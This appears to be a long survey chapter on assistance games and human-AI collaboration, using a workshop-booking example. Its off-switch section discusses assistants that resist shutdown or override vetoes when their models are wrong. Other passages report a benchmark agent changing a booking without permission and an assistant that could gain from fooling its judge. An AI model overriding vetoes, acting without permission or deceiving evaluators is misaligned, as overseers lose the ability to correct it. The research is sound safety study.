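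When β is positive, the Boltzmann rule assumes that a person tends to act in ways that serve her goals. With β = −1, the assistant would assume that she tends to defeat her own purposes, and the same click on the station listing would lower its belief that she wants easy access from 0.5 to 0.193. No amount of data can establish that β is positive. Designers choose a positive β because they would choose it for anyone they know, which seems a good reason, but it means that the assistant's assumption comes from them and was not learned.

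Other ways around the theorem also rely on assumptions. Theories of resource rationality treat biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, which would narrow down the possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they certainly do not. Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data while assuming that it is close to noisily rational. Asking the person does not avoid the theorem either, because an answer is just more behaviour in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, and the self-defeating host would give self-defeating answers. CLIPS can learn from speech only because it assumes that people say part of what they really plan.

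These assumptions are easy to accept for a workshop, and designers need not worry about the malicious host. Ordinary cases are harder. If the person books the community hall, she may be thrifty, or she may have compared the two rents and forgotten that the hall needs a hired coach. Both explanations fit everything she has done so far, but they call for different help. If the assistant mentions the price of the coach and she says "oh, I forgot about that", most people would believe her. An assistant can do the same only if its human model includes the assumption that such remarks are usually sincere.

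## Choosing helpful actions while the goal is uncertain

After the person opened the listing for the room beside the station, the assistant assigned a probability of 0.638 to her wanting easy access. This probability alone does not determine whether the assistant should book the room, hold a different one, or wait until she reveals more about her goal. If the assistant always acted on the most likely goal, it would treat a probability of 0.638 the same as one of 0.99.

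### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players who want the same thing, and only one of them knows what it is. Fern and colleagues proposed an early version in 2014, the hidden-goal MDP. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work uses, and many researchers still call these games by that title, or CIRL for short. A game consists of:

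- a set of states *s*;
- a set of actions aᴴ for the person and a set of actions aᴬ for the assistant;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ), which now depends on both actions;
- a hidden parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants and which only she observes;
- a shared reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ);
- a starting distribution over *s* and θ, which both players know, and a discount factor γ.

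In the workshop, θ says whether the person wants easy access or low cost. Her policy πᴴ can depend on θ. The assistant's policy πᴬ can depend only on what has happened so far. The two policies together earn the joint expected return:

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ)]

In the game, the assistant's aim is always that the person gets what she wants, and it gets better at this as it learns about θ. Sharing her reward does not mean taking over her desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which learns from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. The game's definition includes no separate reward for teaching or learning, which are worthwhile only because a better-informed assistant helps more.

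Suppose now that the designers fix a human model, for example the Boltzmann rule. The assistant then faces a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), and the person becomes part of the environment, since her actions follow known probabilities once θ is given:

T(s′ | s, aᴬ, θ) = Σ_{aᴴ} πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ)

The reward averages over her actions in the same way. The assistant also updates its belief by observing her action. The assistant's best policy given this fixed human model is called its best response. Fern and colleagues modelled assistance this way throughout, so the person in their version has no reason to change her behaviour to help the assistant.

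Finding the best *pair* of policies is harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this problem also reduces to a POMDP, and that the assistant needs to remember only its current belief and the state. In that POMDP, an imaginary coordinator tells the person what to do for every θ she might have. With three actions and twenty possible goals, the coordinator must choose among 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sets of instructions at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by exploiting the person's knowledge of everything relevant. Its method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

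### Booking, hedging or waiting

Suppose that booking the right venue is worth 10 and booking the wrong one −5. If the assistant assigns a probability of 0.638 to the goal of easy access, booking the station room is worth 0.638 × 10 − 0.362 × 5 = 4.57. The assistant could instead hold a compromise venue, a moderately priced college hall with a lift, a short bus ride from the station. This is worth 6 whichever goal she has. It could also wait a turn, learn the goal and then book correctly. If the delay multiplies the value by 0.9, because rooms are filling slowly, waiting is worth 9. If it multiplies the value by 0.5, waiting is worth 5.

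| Action | Belief 0.638 | Belief 0.914 |
|---|---|---|
| Book the station room now | 4.57 | 8.71 |
| Hold the compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, slow market (× 0.9) | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, fast market (× 0.5) | 5 | 5 |

At a belief of 0.638, the assistant should wait if the market is slow and hold the compromise if it is fast. It should not act on its best guess in either case. The right-hand column uses the belief after she asks for "somewhere central". Waiting is still slightly better in a slow market, but in a fast one the assistant should now book the station room. Caution, hedging and decisiveness all follow from maximising expected reward, so nobody has to program them separately.

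The example favors waiting because it assumes that one turn reveals the goal. Suppose instead that the assistant will only learn whether she says "central", with the probabilities used earlier (0.6 if she wants easy access, 0.1 if she wants low cost). She will say it with probability 0.419, and booking the station room will then be worth about 8.70. If she doesn't, the probability that she wants easy access falls to 0.439, and the compromise, worth 6, is best. The expected value of waiting is therefore 7.13, or 6.42 if the delay reduces the value by a tenth, which is still slightly better than the compromise. Asking her may produce better evidence but has its own drawback, which the next section discusses.

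### Actions that teach

Inverse planning usually assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person may do better by taking into account that the assistant is watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the assistant makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

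If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one item of each kind is worth 1, so she would make two staples if she were working alone. But an assistant that sees her make two staples will infer that she prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the assistant's. By the same arithmetic, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Working alone, she would do so only if θ were exactly one half.

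Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea with a simulated robot that watched someone move through a grid and then had to collect rewards by itself. An expert who only sought reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. It learned more from a teacher who visited the good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, teaching did better on every measure. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the teacher to be fairly rational but not perfectly so. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from her actions, and one that expects perfection cannot distinguish between the many goals that share the same best path.

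The assistant can also take the teaching into account. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call the person's behaviour pedagogic when she allows for what the assistant will infer from it, and the assistant's reading pragmatic when it assumes that she does. They keep the Boltzmann rule but change what it applies to:

P(aᴴ | s, b, aᴬ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ))

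Q is the best total reward the *team* can expect, so it has a plus sign, whereas the cost in the earlier rule had a minus sign. Q also depends on the assistant's belief *b*. The value of her action depends partly on the belief it will produce, and that belief depends on how the assistant expects her to choose. Fisac and colleagues therefore solve for her choices and the assistant's interpretation together, looking for a fixed point at which the two are consistent.

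In one of their examples, a person wants to make soup while the assistant expects salad. She does nothing on her second turn. A literal assistant, which assumes she acts as if it already knew her goal, learns too little from this. From the same actions, a pragmatic assistant infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, and it switches to soup. The table shows how often simulated pairs cooked the right dish when there were four recipes.

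| Person's rationality | Literal assistant, person not teaching | Pragmatic assistant, person teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The simulated person in each column behaves exactly as her assistant expects. Real people may not, and the table does not include a pragmatic assistant paired with someone who is not trying to teach. Such an assistant might mistake an idle pause for a message. There may also be more than one fixed point. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, "blue means blue" and "blue means red" both work as long as the partners adopt the same convention. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more natural one, but they do not model how this happens.

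It also assumes that the person knows what the assistant currently believes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, drop this assumption and have her estimate the assistant's belief from its actions. Their program keeps 100 guesses at that belief, gives more weight to those that would explain the assistant's latest action, and resamples in proportion to the weights. With simulated people in a cooking task and a grid task, the method did better than three alternatives. But the estimate took about 80 steps to match the assistant's actual belief when β was 10 and about 260 when β was 1, and it never matched when β was 0.5. Organising a workshop takes fewer than 260 moves, so a real assistant would do better to tell the person what it thinks she wants.

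Li and colleagues also found that estimating the assistant's belief correctly did not guarantee a good outcome. People with a β of 10 tracked the assistant's belief best, but the assistant learned their goal less well than it learned the goal of people with a β of 5. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach. Whatever the cause, to correct the assistant, a person must know that it is wrong and do something that would look different if her goal were different.

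### When one round is enough

Full solutions of this kind still take a lot of computation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of games in which a single exchange resolves the uncertainty about the goal. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape, so she puts her block at the side.

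A literal robot learns little from this, because someone who wanted the second shape would also have started at the side half the time. If *b* is the robot's initial belief in the first shape, even a perfectly rational person can raise it only to 2b / (1 + b). A belief of 0.25, for example, rises to 0.4. The robot still believes the second shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put hers on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side and completed the same wrong shape. Whenever *b* is below one third, she cannot prevent this outcome.

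The same ceiling applies in the workshop. When *b* is one half, the formula gives two thirds, which is the limit that the belief in easy access approached earlier as β grew.

A pragmatic robot also considers what the person would have done if she had wanted the second shape. She would have put her block on top, because she loses nothing by doing so and it makes her goal clear even to a literal robot. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape. To work this out, the robot simulates a person who ignores it, then a literal robot that watches that person, then a person who anticipates the literal robot. It interprets the real person's actions as those of that last person. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the result is optimal for the whole game when every goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses nothing by signalling. Computing it takes time proportional to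 the product of the number of goals, the number of actions available to the person and the number available to the robot.

The proof holds only if the person is perfectly rational, or close to it. If the simulated literal robot almost always takes its best action, and the initial belief is below one third, the person's β must grow exponentially for the signal to stay clear. The experiments involved no people. In the workshop example, the assistant would treat one click on the station listing as proof that the host wants easy access, because a thrifty host would have clicked on the hall to avoid misleading it. This inference is reasonable if she knows that the assistant is drawing conclusions from her clicks, but a serious mistake if she is only browsing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, and reply that a pragmatic robot at least responds more readily to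 what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

Most of the games described so far have only a few possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person follows a blueprint to build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. There are over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment. Both partners earn 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each wrong one.

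Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more frequent when high rewards tend to follow them. PPO could build a house when it knew the goal. When the goal was hidden, the assistant had to learn to guess the house and to act on the guess at the same time. The reward signal was very noisy, because part of it came from the person's actions and a sensible guess could still be wrong and lose a point. Early in training, placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The basic version built none of the house, and a heavily tuned version built about 7 per cent.

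One of the adjustments rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes that incentive.

AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search ahead because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor what a move is worth to her, so the network has to predict both. It reads the history so far and has four outputs, or heads:

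- a policy head suggests promising actions for the assistant;
- a value head estimates how much reward is still to come;
- a goal head gives the probability of each kind of block in each cell of the finished house;
- a human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations. In each, it selects an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried, samples a reply from the human-action head, and scores the pair by averaging over the goal head's probabilities. It continues until it reaches a situation it has not yet considered, uses the value head to estimate that situation's value, and passes the result back up the tree. Training then moves the policy head towards the actions the search favoured and corrects the other three heads against what happened.

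The goal head also avoids the long list of goals that limits methods such as CLIPS. The reward counts blocks one at a time, so the probabilities for each cell are enough to score a move without listing whole houses. Many other tasks are harder to score in separate parts. The workshop's host would get some value from a venue with a lift or from one with a quiet room, but a lift that leads only to the noisy room may be worth nothing.

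Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by imitation, roughly as today's chatbots are in the early stages of their training. It learned first from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from recordings of an expert helping people. Simulated people made an average of 245 placements and removals when building alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. They also finished slightly more of the house with AssistanceZero, which built about 26 per cent of it.

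Sixteen people then built houses under each condition. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it handled corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra row.

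This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, but the comparison has limits. The expert recordings came from only nine sessions, so the imitation-trained assistant had little data to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test training on human ratings, the usual next stage for chatbots, because it does not fit the game easily. Performance also depended heavily on the simulated people used in training. Assistants trained with near-optimal partners did worst, and the final version used piKL, a human model that combines imitation with search. Finally, every participant had a blueprint. The workshop host has none, although an assistance game assumes that she knows θ from the start.

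For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating messages as actions and a written description of the user's task as θ. A second model, given this description, would judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions and to have less reason to deceive the user, since doing so would not fool the judge. This seems right but incomplete, because the assistant would then gain from fooling the judge.

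### How much learning can guarantee

AssistanceZero learns from simulated people before it works with a real one. When the partners instead learn to work together as they go, there is a limit to what efficient methods can guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a short game that the same two partners repeat for T rounds. In each round, the person observes her current preference θ and acts. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

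They compare the total with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, chosen with hindsight. For a fraction α, the regret is:

α · (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward actually earned)

If this grows more slowly than T, the partners' average joint reward per round eventually reaches at least a fraction α of the best possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give computationally efficient learning methods that achieve α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee more in every such game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

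The number of possible conventions makes the search difficult. If the person has ten possible preferences and three things she can say, and the assistant has four possible responses, there are 3¹⁰ × 4³, or nearly 3.8 million, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simplify the search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu. The menu lists one response for each thing the person might say, and she picks the entry that best suits her current preference. Adding an entry to a short menu helps at least as much as adding it to a longer menu that includes all the short menu's entries. This property, called submodularity, makes good approximations possible.

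The number 1 − 1/e comes from the approximation, which first solves an easier problem where a menu may contain fractions of entries, then rounds them to whole ones. Suppose any of *k* entries would satisfy the person and the menu contains 1/k of each. She counts as fully satisfied in the easier problem because the fractions add up to 1. Rounding then keeps each entry independently with probability 1/k, so the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1 − 1/e as *k* grows.

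The person and the assistant must both learn without a central planner. One method has the person change her policy only rarely and the assistant adapt quickly each time she does. Its regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the two agree in advance on a code she can use to announce a new convention, regret grows roughly as √T, which is the best possible rate.

The bound limits what can be guaranteed across all games. Many games are easier than the worst one, so an assistant will not necessarily lose 37 per cent of the reward. The result also relies on narrow assumptions. Preferences, actions and responses come from finite sets, and the sequence of preferences is fixed before play starts, so θ cannot change in reaction to what the assistant does. The assistant sees the reward after each round, as if the host scored every booking. Each round is a separate task, whereas organising a workshop takes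 many steps towards one goal, a case that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open. Perhaps the strangest assumption is that the person, like the assistant, runs a learning algorithm. The positive result therefore shows what a well-coordinated pair could achieve, but is weaker evidence about a host who simply talks to her assistant.

### Whether uncertainty makes an assistant defer

Much of the interest in assistance games comes from a safety argument. An assistant that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it could then no longer reach the goal, but an assistant that is uncertain might allow this, because a person who switches it off probably has a good reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) formalizes this argument.

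In that game, the assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to her, but the assistant has only a belief about U. Switching off is worth 0. If she is rational, she allows the action exactly when U is positive, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is at least max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options, and it is strictly greater whenever the assistant believes U could be either positive or negative.

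In the workshop, booking the station room at a belief of 0.638 has an expected value of 4.57. If the assistant proposes the booking and the person vetoes it whenever it is wrong, she prevents the loss of 5 and the expected value rises to 6.38. The assistant does not need a rule telling it to respect a veto, because giving her one raises the expected value by 1.81.

The incentive to defer is weaker, however, when people make mistakes, a point also made in the paper on the off-switch game. Suppose that the host gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, in either direction. Deferring is then better only while the belief is below 0.905. After she asks for "somewhere central", the belief is 0.914, and the assistant does slightly better by booking without asking (8.71 against 8.66), because the expected loss from her mistaken vetoes is larger than the expected gain from her correct ones.

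In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey objects that this conclusion may rest on a bad model. He constructs cases in which a mistake in the assistant's reward function or prior removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. The same problem can arise in the workshop example. The belief of 0.914 falls to 0.477 once the list includes a third goal, restaurants nearby. If the station room would be wrong for that goal, booking it is worth 2.16 and deferring is worth 4.40, so the assistant should defer. An assistant whose designers forgot the third goal overrides her instead, when her veto matters most.

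Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have raised a related objection that applies even without a programming error. In the off-switch game, the assistant defers to the user because her decisions give it information. Once it has learned all it expects to learn from her, it has no reason to keep deferring and will act on its own estimate of what she wants. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It does little harm if the estimate is right, but if the estimate is wrong in a way that her behaviour cannot reveal, she can no longer correct it.

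A broad enough prior, a common reply to this problem, works only if the human model is also right, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot confirm that it is. The reply is that an assistant that never gives the true goal a probability of zero will learn it from enough evidence, and will then rarely need stopping. The evidence can also come too late. In the blocks example, the literal robot gave the true shape some probability, but the structure was finished before the evidence could correct its belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's pragmatic robot avoids this from any initial belief, provided that the person's actions are the signals it takes them for.

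Carey's own suggestion seems more dependable. He argues that an assistant should obey a shutdown command under much weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of it works correctly. In the workshop example, the designers could require the host's approval for every booking, whatever the assistant believes. This rule lowers the expected value by 0.05 at a belief of 0.914 if the two-goal model is right, but raises it by 2.25 if the model was missing the third goal. The assistant's uncertainty still helps it choose good proposals, but the host's ability to stop it no longer depends on that uncertainty being well calibrated.

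### Widening options without inferring a goal

Since so many of these problems come from inferring the goal, some researchers have tried to do without the inference. An assistant can often help by leaving the person able to do more, whatever she turns out to want. Information theory offers a measure of this, called empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow:

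E(s) = max I(Aᴴ; S′ | s), taken over all ways of choosing her actions

If the result of each of the host's actions is certain, her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. Suppose the assistant can place free holds on both venues until Friday. The host can then still choose either one, which gives her one bit of empowerment over the venue. Booking either venue immediately would reduce this to zero. An empowering assistant needs no belief about cost or access to place both holds, so a forgotten goal cannot mislead it about what she wants.

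In *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, Du and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to simulated tasks that included helping someone land a spacecraft. Computing empowerment exactly is hard when there are many states. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate it from data.

The measure ignores what the options are worth. Ten caterers with nearly identical menus count for more than two that differ in the one respect the host cares about. An assistant that only preserves options also has no reason to give any up, so it will hold both venues on Friday when it ought to book one. It needs an accurate model of what the host's actions can bring about, including which actions she would think of taking, because a hold she does not know about gives her no real choice. Preserving her options can also reduce other people's, for example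 if the two holds keep another group from finding a room.

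## Deciding when to ask and who acts next

An assistant can wait to see whether the person's next click or remark shows what she wants, or it can ask her. Asking takes time and interrupts whatever she is doing. Decision theorists weigh these options by calculating the value of information, which is how much better the assistant can expect to do if it hears the answer before it acts.

### When a question is worth its cost

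Let U be the worth of the outcome, *a* an action and *o* an answer that the person might give. The value of information is:

VOI = Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[U | a, o] − maxₐ E[U | a]

The first term is the average result if the assistant hears the answer and then takes the best action given that answer. The second is the result of the best action without asking. The assistant should ask when VOI is greater than *c*, the penalty for asking.

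After the host asked for "somewhere central", the assistant believed with probability 0.914 that she wanted easy access, and booking the station room was worth about 8.7. With a reliable answer, the assistant would always book the right venue, which is worth 10, so the answer is worth about 1.3. If interrupting her subtracts 1, asking first and then booking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask, but only by a margin of about 0.3.

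At a belief of *p*, booking the station room is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), or 15p − 5. This reaches 9 when *p* is 14/15, or 0.933, and above that threshold the assistant should book without asking. More generally, if the right choice gains G and the wrong one loses L, the threshold is:

p* = 1 − c / (G + L)

The table gives the threshold for three decisions and three costs of interrupting.

| Decision | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
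|---|---|---|---|
| Biscuits for the coffee break (right 2, wrong −1) | 0.833 | 0.667 | never ask |
| Venue (right 10, wrong −5) | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.800 |
| Venue with a non-refundable deposit (right 10, wrong −20) | 0.983 | 0.967 | 0.900 |

An assistant that used the same confidence threshold for every decision, say 90 per cent, would ask the host an unnecessary question about biscuits when it was 85 per cent sure of the answer, and would pay a non-refundable deposit when it was only 92 per cent sure and should have asked first.

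A safe fallback makes questions less valuable. The compromise venue is worth 6 whatever the host wants, so even a perfect answer adds at most 4. If she is giving a talk and an interruption would subtract 5, the assistant should not ask about the venue, however unsure it is.

Unreliable answers have a similar effect. If the host answers wrongly one time in twenty, as in the off-switch example, the value of asking at a belief of 0.914 falls from about 1.3 to 0.7. This is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the assistant should not ask. If it did ask and she said "low cost", it would now hold the compromise venue, because it would fully trust neither her answer nor its earlier belief.

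A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, an assistant choosing between two venues that both have ample parking has no reason to ask how many guests will drive.

### A drone that asks or watches

A 2026 search-and-rescue drone system applies this last point to route planning. The drone receives a command such as "Get the medicine from the box and deliver it to the person", but it detects several boxes and a net and cannot determine which of them it can fly past. Its planner searches for the best route under each hypothesis about the obstacles. It then works backwards from the possible answers to find the least burdensome set of questions, leaving out any obstacle that would not affect the route.

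In flights in a 12 by 6 metre indoor space, the drone asked an average of 1.3 questions per command, 51.9 per cent fewer than the 2.7 asked by a version that asked about every uncertainty. Both versions always completed the task. A version that never asked succeeded with only one command in three, because it flew to the nearest box, which was an obstacle. The 51.9 per cent figure comes from just three commands, although 25 simulated scenarios gave a similar reduction of 56.8 per cent.

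In its other mode, the drone asks no questions. It watches where a person is steering a ground vehicle and estimates which task they are heading for. If that task needs both of them, the drone goes there too. Otherwise, it takes a different one. In physical tests, this cut the time to finish all the tasks by 25.4 per cent, from 27.6 to 20.6 seconds, compared with a drone that always went to the nearest unfinished task. In simulation, the reduction was 23.0 per cent.

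The two main savings come from different tasks and different baselines, so they can't be added together. The task setting also determines in advance which mode the drone uses. Its designers leave it to future work to build a drone that watches first and asks when its confidence drops. An assistant planning a workshop would have to work that way.

### Sharing the initiative

In mixed-initiative planning, either partner may propose a step, carry one out, ask a question or hand the next step to the other. The host may mention the two guests in wheelchairs before the assistant asks about access. The assistant may ask her to call the caterer because he only gives discounts to people he knows.

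Designers have usually used fixed modes and rules, such as "ask before spending more than 100 euros", to decide when a system should ask and who acts next. *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes making these decisions part of the planning problem by adding an interaction context to the state of a Markov decision process (MDP). The context records who holds the initiative, how responsive the other partner is likely to be, and whether the work is going normally or recovering from a problem. Asking, waiting, acting alone and handing over then become actions that standard MDP solution methods can choose among.

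In one example, a robot has to cross a bridge. Normally it can cross by itself, but if there is snow on the bridge, a person must steer it, even if the robot's own model rates this as less efficient. If the person's attention is fading, the best policy may be to delay, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, depending on how each choice affects the person's later involvement.

Under such a policy, the assistant may skip a question that looks worthwhile by itself. Suppose that an answer about biscuits is worth 0.5 to the assistant and that giving it lowers the host's utility by 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2. Every question also makes her 10 percentage points less likely to answer the next one, which is about the venue. At a belief of 0.638, asking about the venue is worth 3 more than the best alternative (9 against 6), so asking about biscuits first loses another 0.3 in expected value. That is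 more than the net gain of 0.2, so the assistant should choose the biscuits itself.

Shekhar and colleagues have published only a three-page summary, leaving the proofs and experiments to a longer version. Their model leaves out what each partner believes about the other, which keeps it small enough to solve. As an ordinary MDP, however, it treats the person's attentiveness as known. If a host hasn't replied for an hour, an assistant with no other information cannot tell whether she is annoyed, busy or asleep. Treating her attentiveness as hidden would turn the model back into a POMDP, which is much harder to solve.

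### Why language models guess instead of asking

Training a language model to give the best single reply favours guessing over asking. At a belief of 0.638, booking the station room has an expected value of 4.57. A question scored immediately is worth −1, because it takes some of the host's attention and books nothing, but over the whole conversation it is worth 9. Human raters who compare two replies to the same message tend to favour the guess too, because a finished draft of the invitation looks more useful than a question about who is coming.

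The remedy is to reward a reply for how the conversation turns out, as CollabLLM (Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and others, 2025) does in training. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation. This lets a good question earn credit for the better draft it makes possible two turns later. The method needs too many conversations to hold with real people, so it depends on how well the second model imitates a user.

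### Switching the questions off

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*, measured what a person's involvement adds on 397 tasks from customer service, coding, research and bargaining. In their set-up, a person can take part in three ways. Clarification supplies missing information, feedback comments on a draft or a result, and control approves, blocks or takes over an action. They define five levels of participation:

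- A1, full automation: the assistant works alone.
- A2, minimal input: it asks only at key points.
- A3, equal partnership: the two go back and forth.
- A4, agent-assisted: the person leads and the assistant helps.
- A5, human-driven: the person is involved throughout, with the assistant on call.

They tested A1, A3 and A4. In one task, a customer wants to change to the next day's cheapest economy flights. At A1, the assistant silently kept the original business cabin and changed the booking without permission. At A3, it asked about the cabin, checked its choice with the customer and got permission before making the change.

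Moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of tasks completed by an average of 8.4 percentage points across five models. GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 13.3 to 66.7 per cent on the research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed none of the research tasks at either level. At A3 it usually delivered a proposal but made very little use of the person, even though it was allowed to ask questions. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, did not improve. All five models were more than a year old at the time, and newer ones may behave differently.

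The average gain does not measure how often ordinary tasks need a person, because Wu and colleagues screened out scenarios that an assistant could have completed just as well alone. The remaining tasks were therefore bound to favour human participation.

A1 also removes feedback and control, so comparing it with A3 does not isolate the effect of asking. Further runs of GPT-4.1 on a subset of tasks tested that effect, some with only clarification switched off and others with only clarification left on. The table gives the average partial credit, in per cent.

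| Why the task needs a person | All three channels | No clarification | Only clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has facts the assistant lacks | 69.8 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| She has unstated requirements | 67.3 | 67.7 | 65.0 |
| An action needs her permission | 47.4 | 47.9 | 42.2 |
| Several people must be reconciled | 55.4 | 58.2 | 53.1 |
| The result needs repeated checking | 49.2 | 48.3 | 42.8 |
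| Her goal changes along the way | 83.3 | 71.7 | 78.0 |

Without clarification, the score fell noticeably in only two of the six groups, and one of those, the tasks with changing goals, has only 18 tasks in the whole benchmark. In the other four, the score barely changed or rose. Feedback probably made up for much of the loss, since a person who sees a wrong draft can correct it without having been asked anything beforehand. Feedback can't fix a mistake in the same way once a contract with a venue has been signed.

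Asking questions looks better on a second measure, the share of tasks failed at A1 that a single channel could rescue. For tasks with unstated requirements, clarification alone rescued 29 per cent and feedback alone 17 per cent. For tasks whose results need repeated checking, clarification alone rescued 14 per cent and feedback alone 31 per cent. However, clarification was a poor substitute for permission. When it was the only channel, the assistant avoided unauthorised actions in 51 per cent of the safety-critical tasks, compared with 100 per cent when control was the only channel.

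More initiative from the person helped on average but sometimes did harm, which suggests that people, like AI systems, can misjudge when to speak. For A4, a simulated user volunteered useful information at a fixed point in the conversation. The share of coding tasks that GPT-4.1 completed rose from 52.2 to 63.5 per cent, and the share of research tasks from 66.7 to 70.0. Although 27 tasks went from failure to success, 13 went from success to failure. A language model that reviewed those 13 attributed seven to information that came too early and six to redundant or distracting information.

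### Simulated users and real people

GPT-4.1 played the person in all these tests. Language models in that role tend to be cooperative, well organised and forthcoming with information. Two 2026 studies examine how much this matters by training assistants with different simulated users and then testing them with real people.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model over whole conversations of up to five exchanges. Judge models scored each conversation with access to the user's ultimate goal, which was hidden from the assistant. Only the simulated user varied. One was a language model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model after further training on the users' side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

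Then 283 people each received one of three kinds of writing task at random, chose a topic from a list and worked on it for at least five turns, with two assistants answering side by side. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing user to the original 50.6 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat user to the original 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3 per cent of the time.

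Tests with simulated users alone would have hidden this failure. The role-play-trained assistant averaged 88.5 out of 100 with the kind of user it had trained with, up from 68.5 for the original assistant. With the WildChat user it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained on that user scored 82.5. Using a larger model as the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant, but a larger WildChat user produced a better one. Greater fluency apparently doesn't make a model behave more like people who write incomplete messages and change their minds.

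The assistants in this study were small, and people tested them only on writing tasks. Suh and colleagues measured which replies people preferred, not how often the assistants asked questions or whether the questions were worth asking. Their result therefore casts doubt on training with role-played users in general, including the kind CollabLLM used, but does not show that such training fails to teach a model to ask questions.

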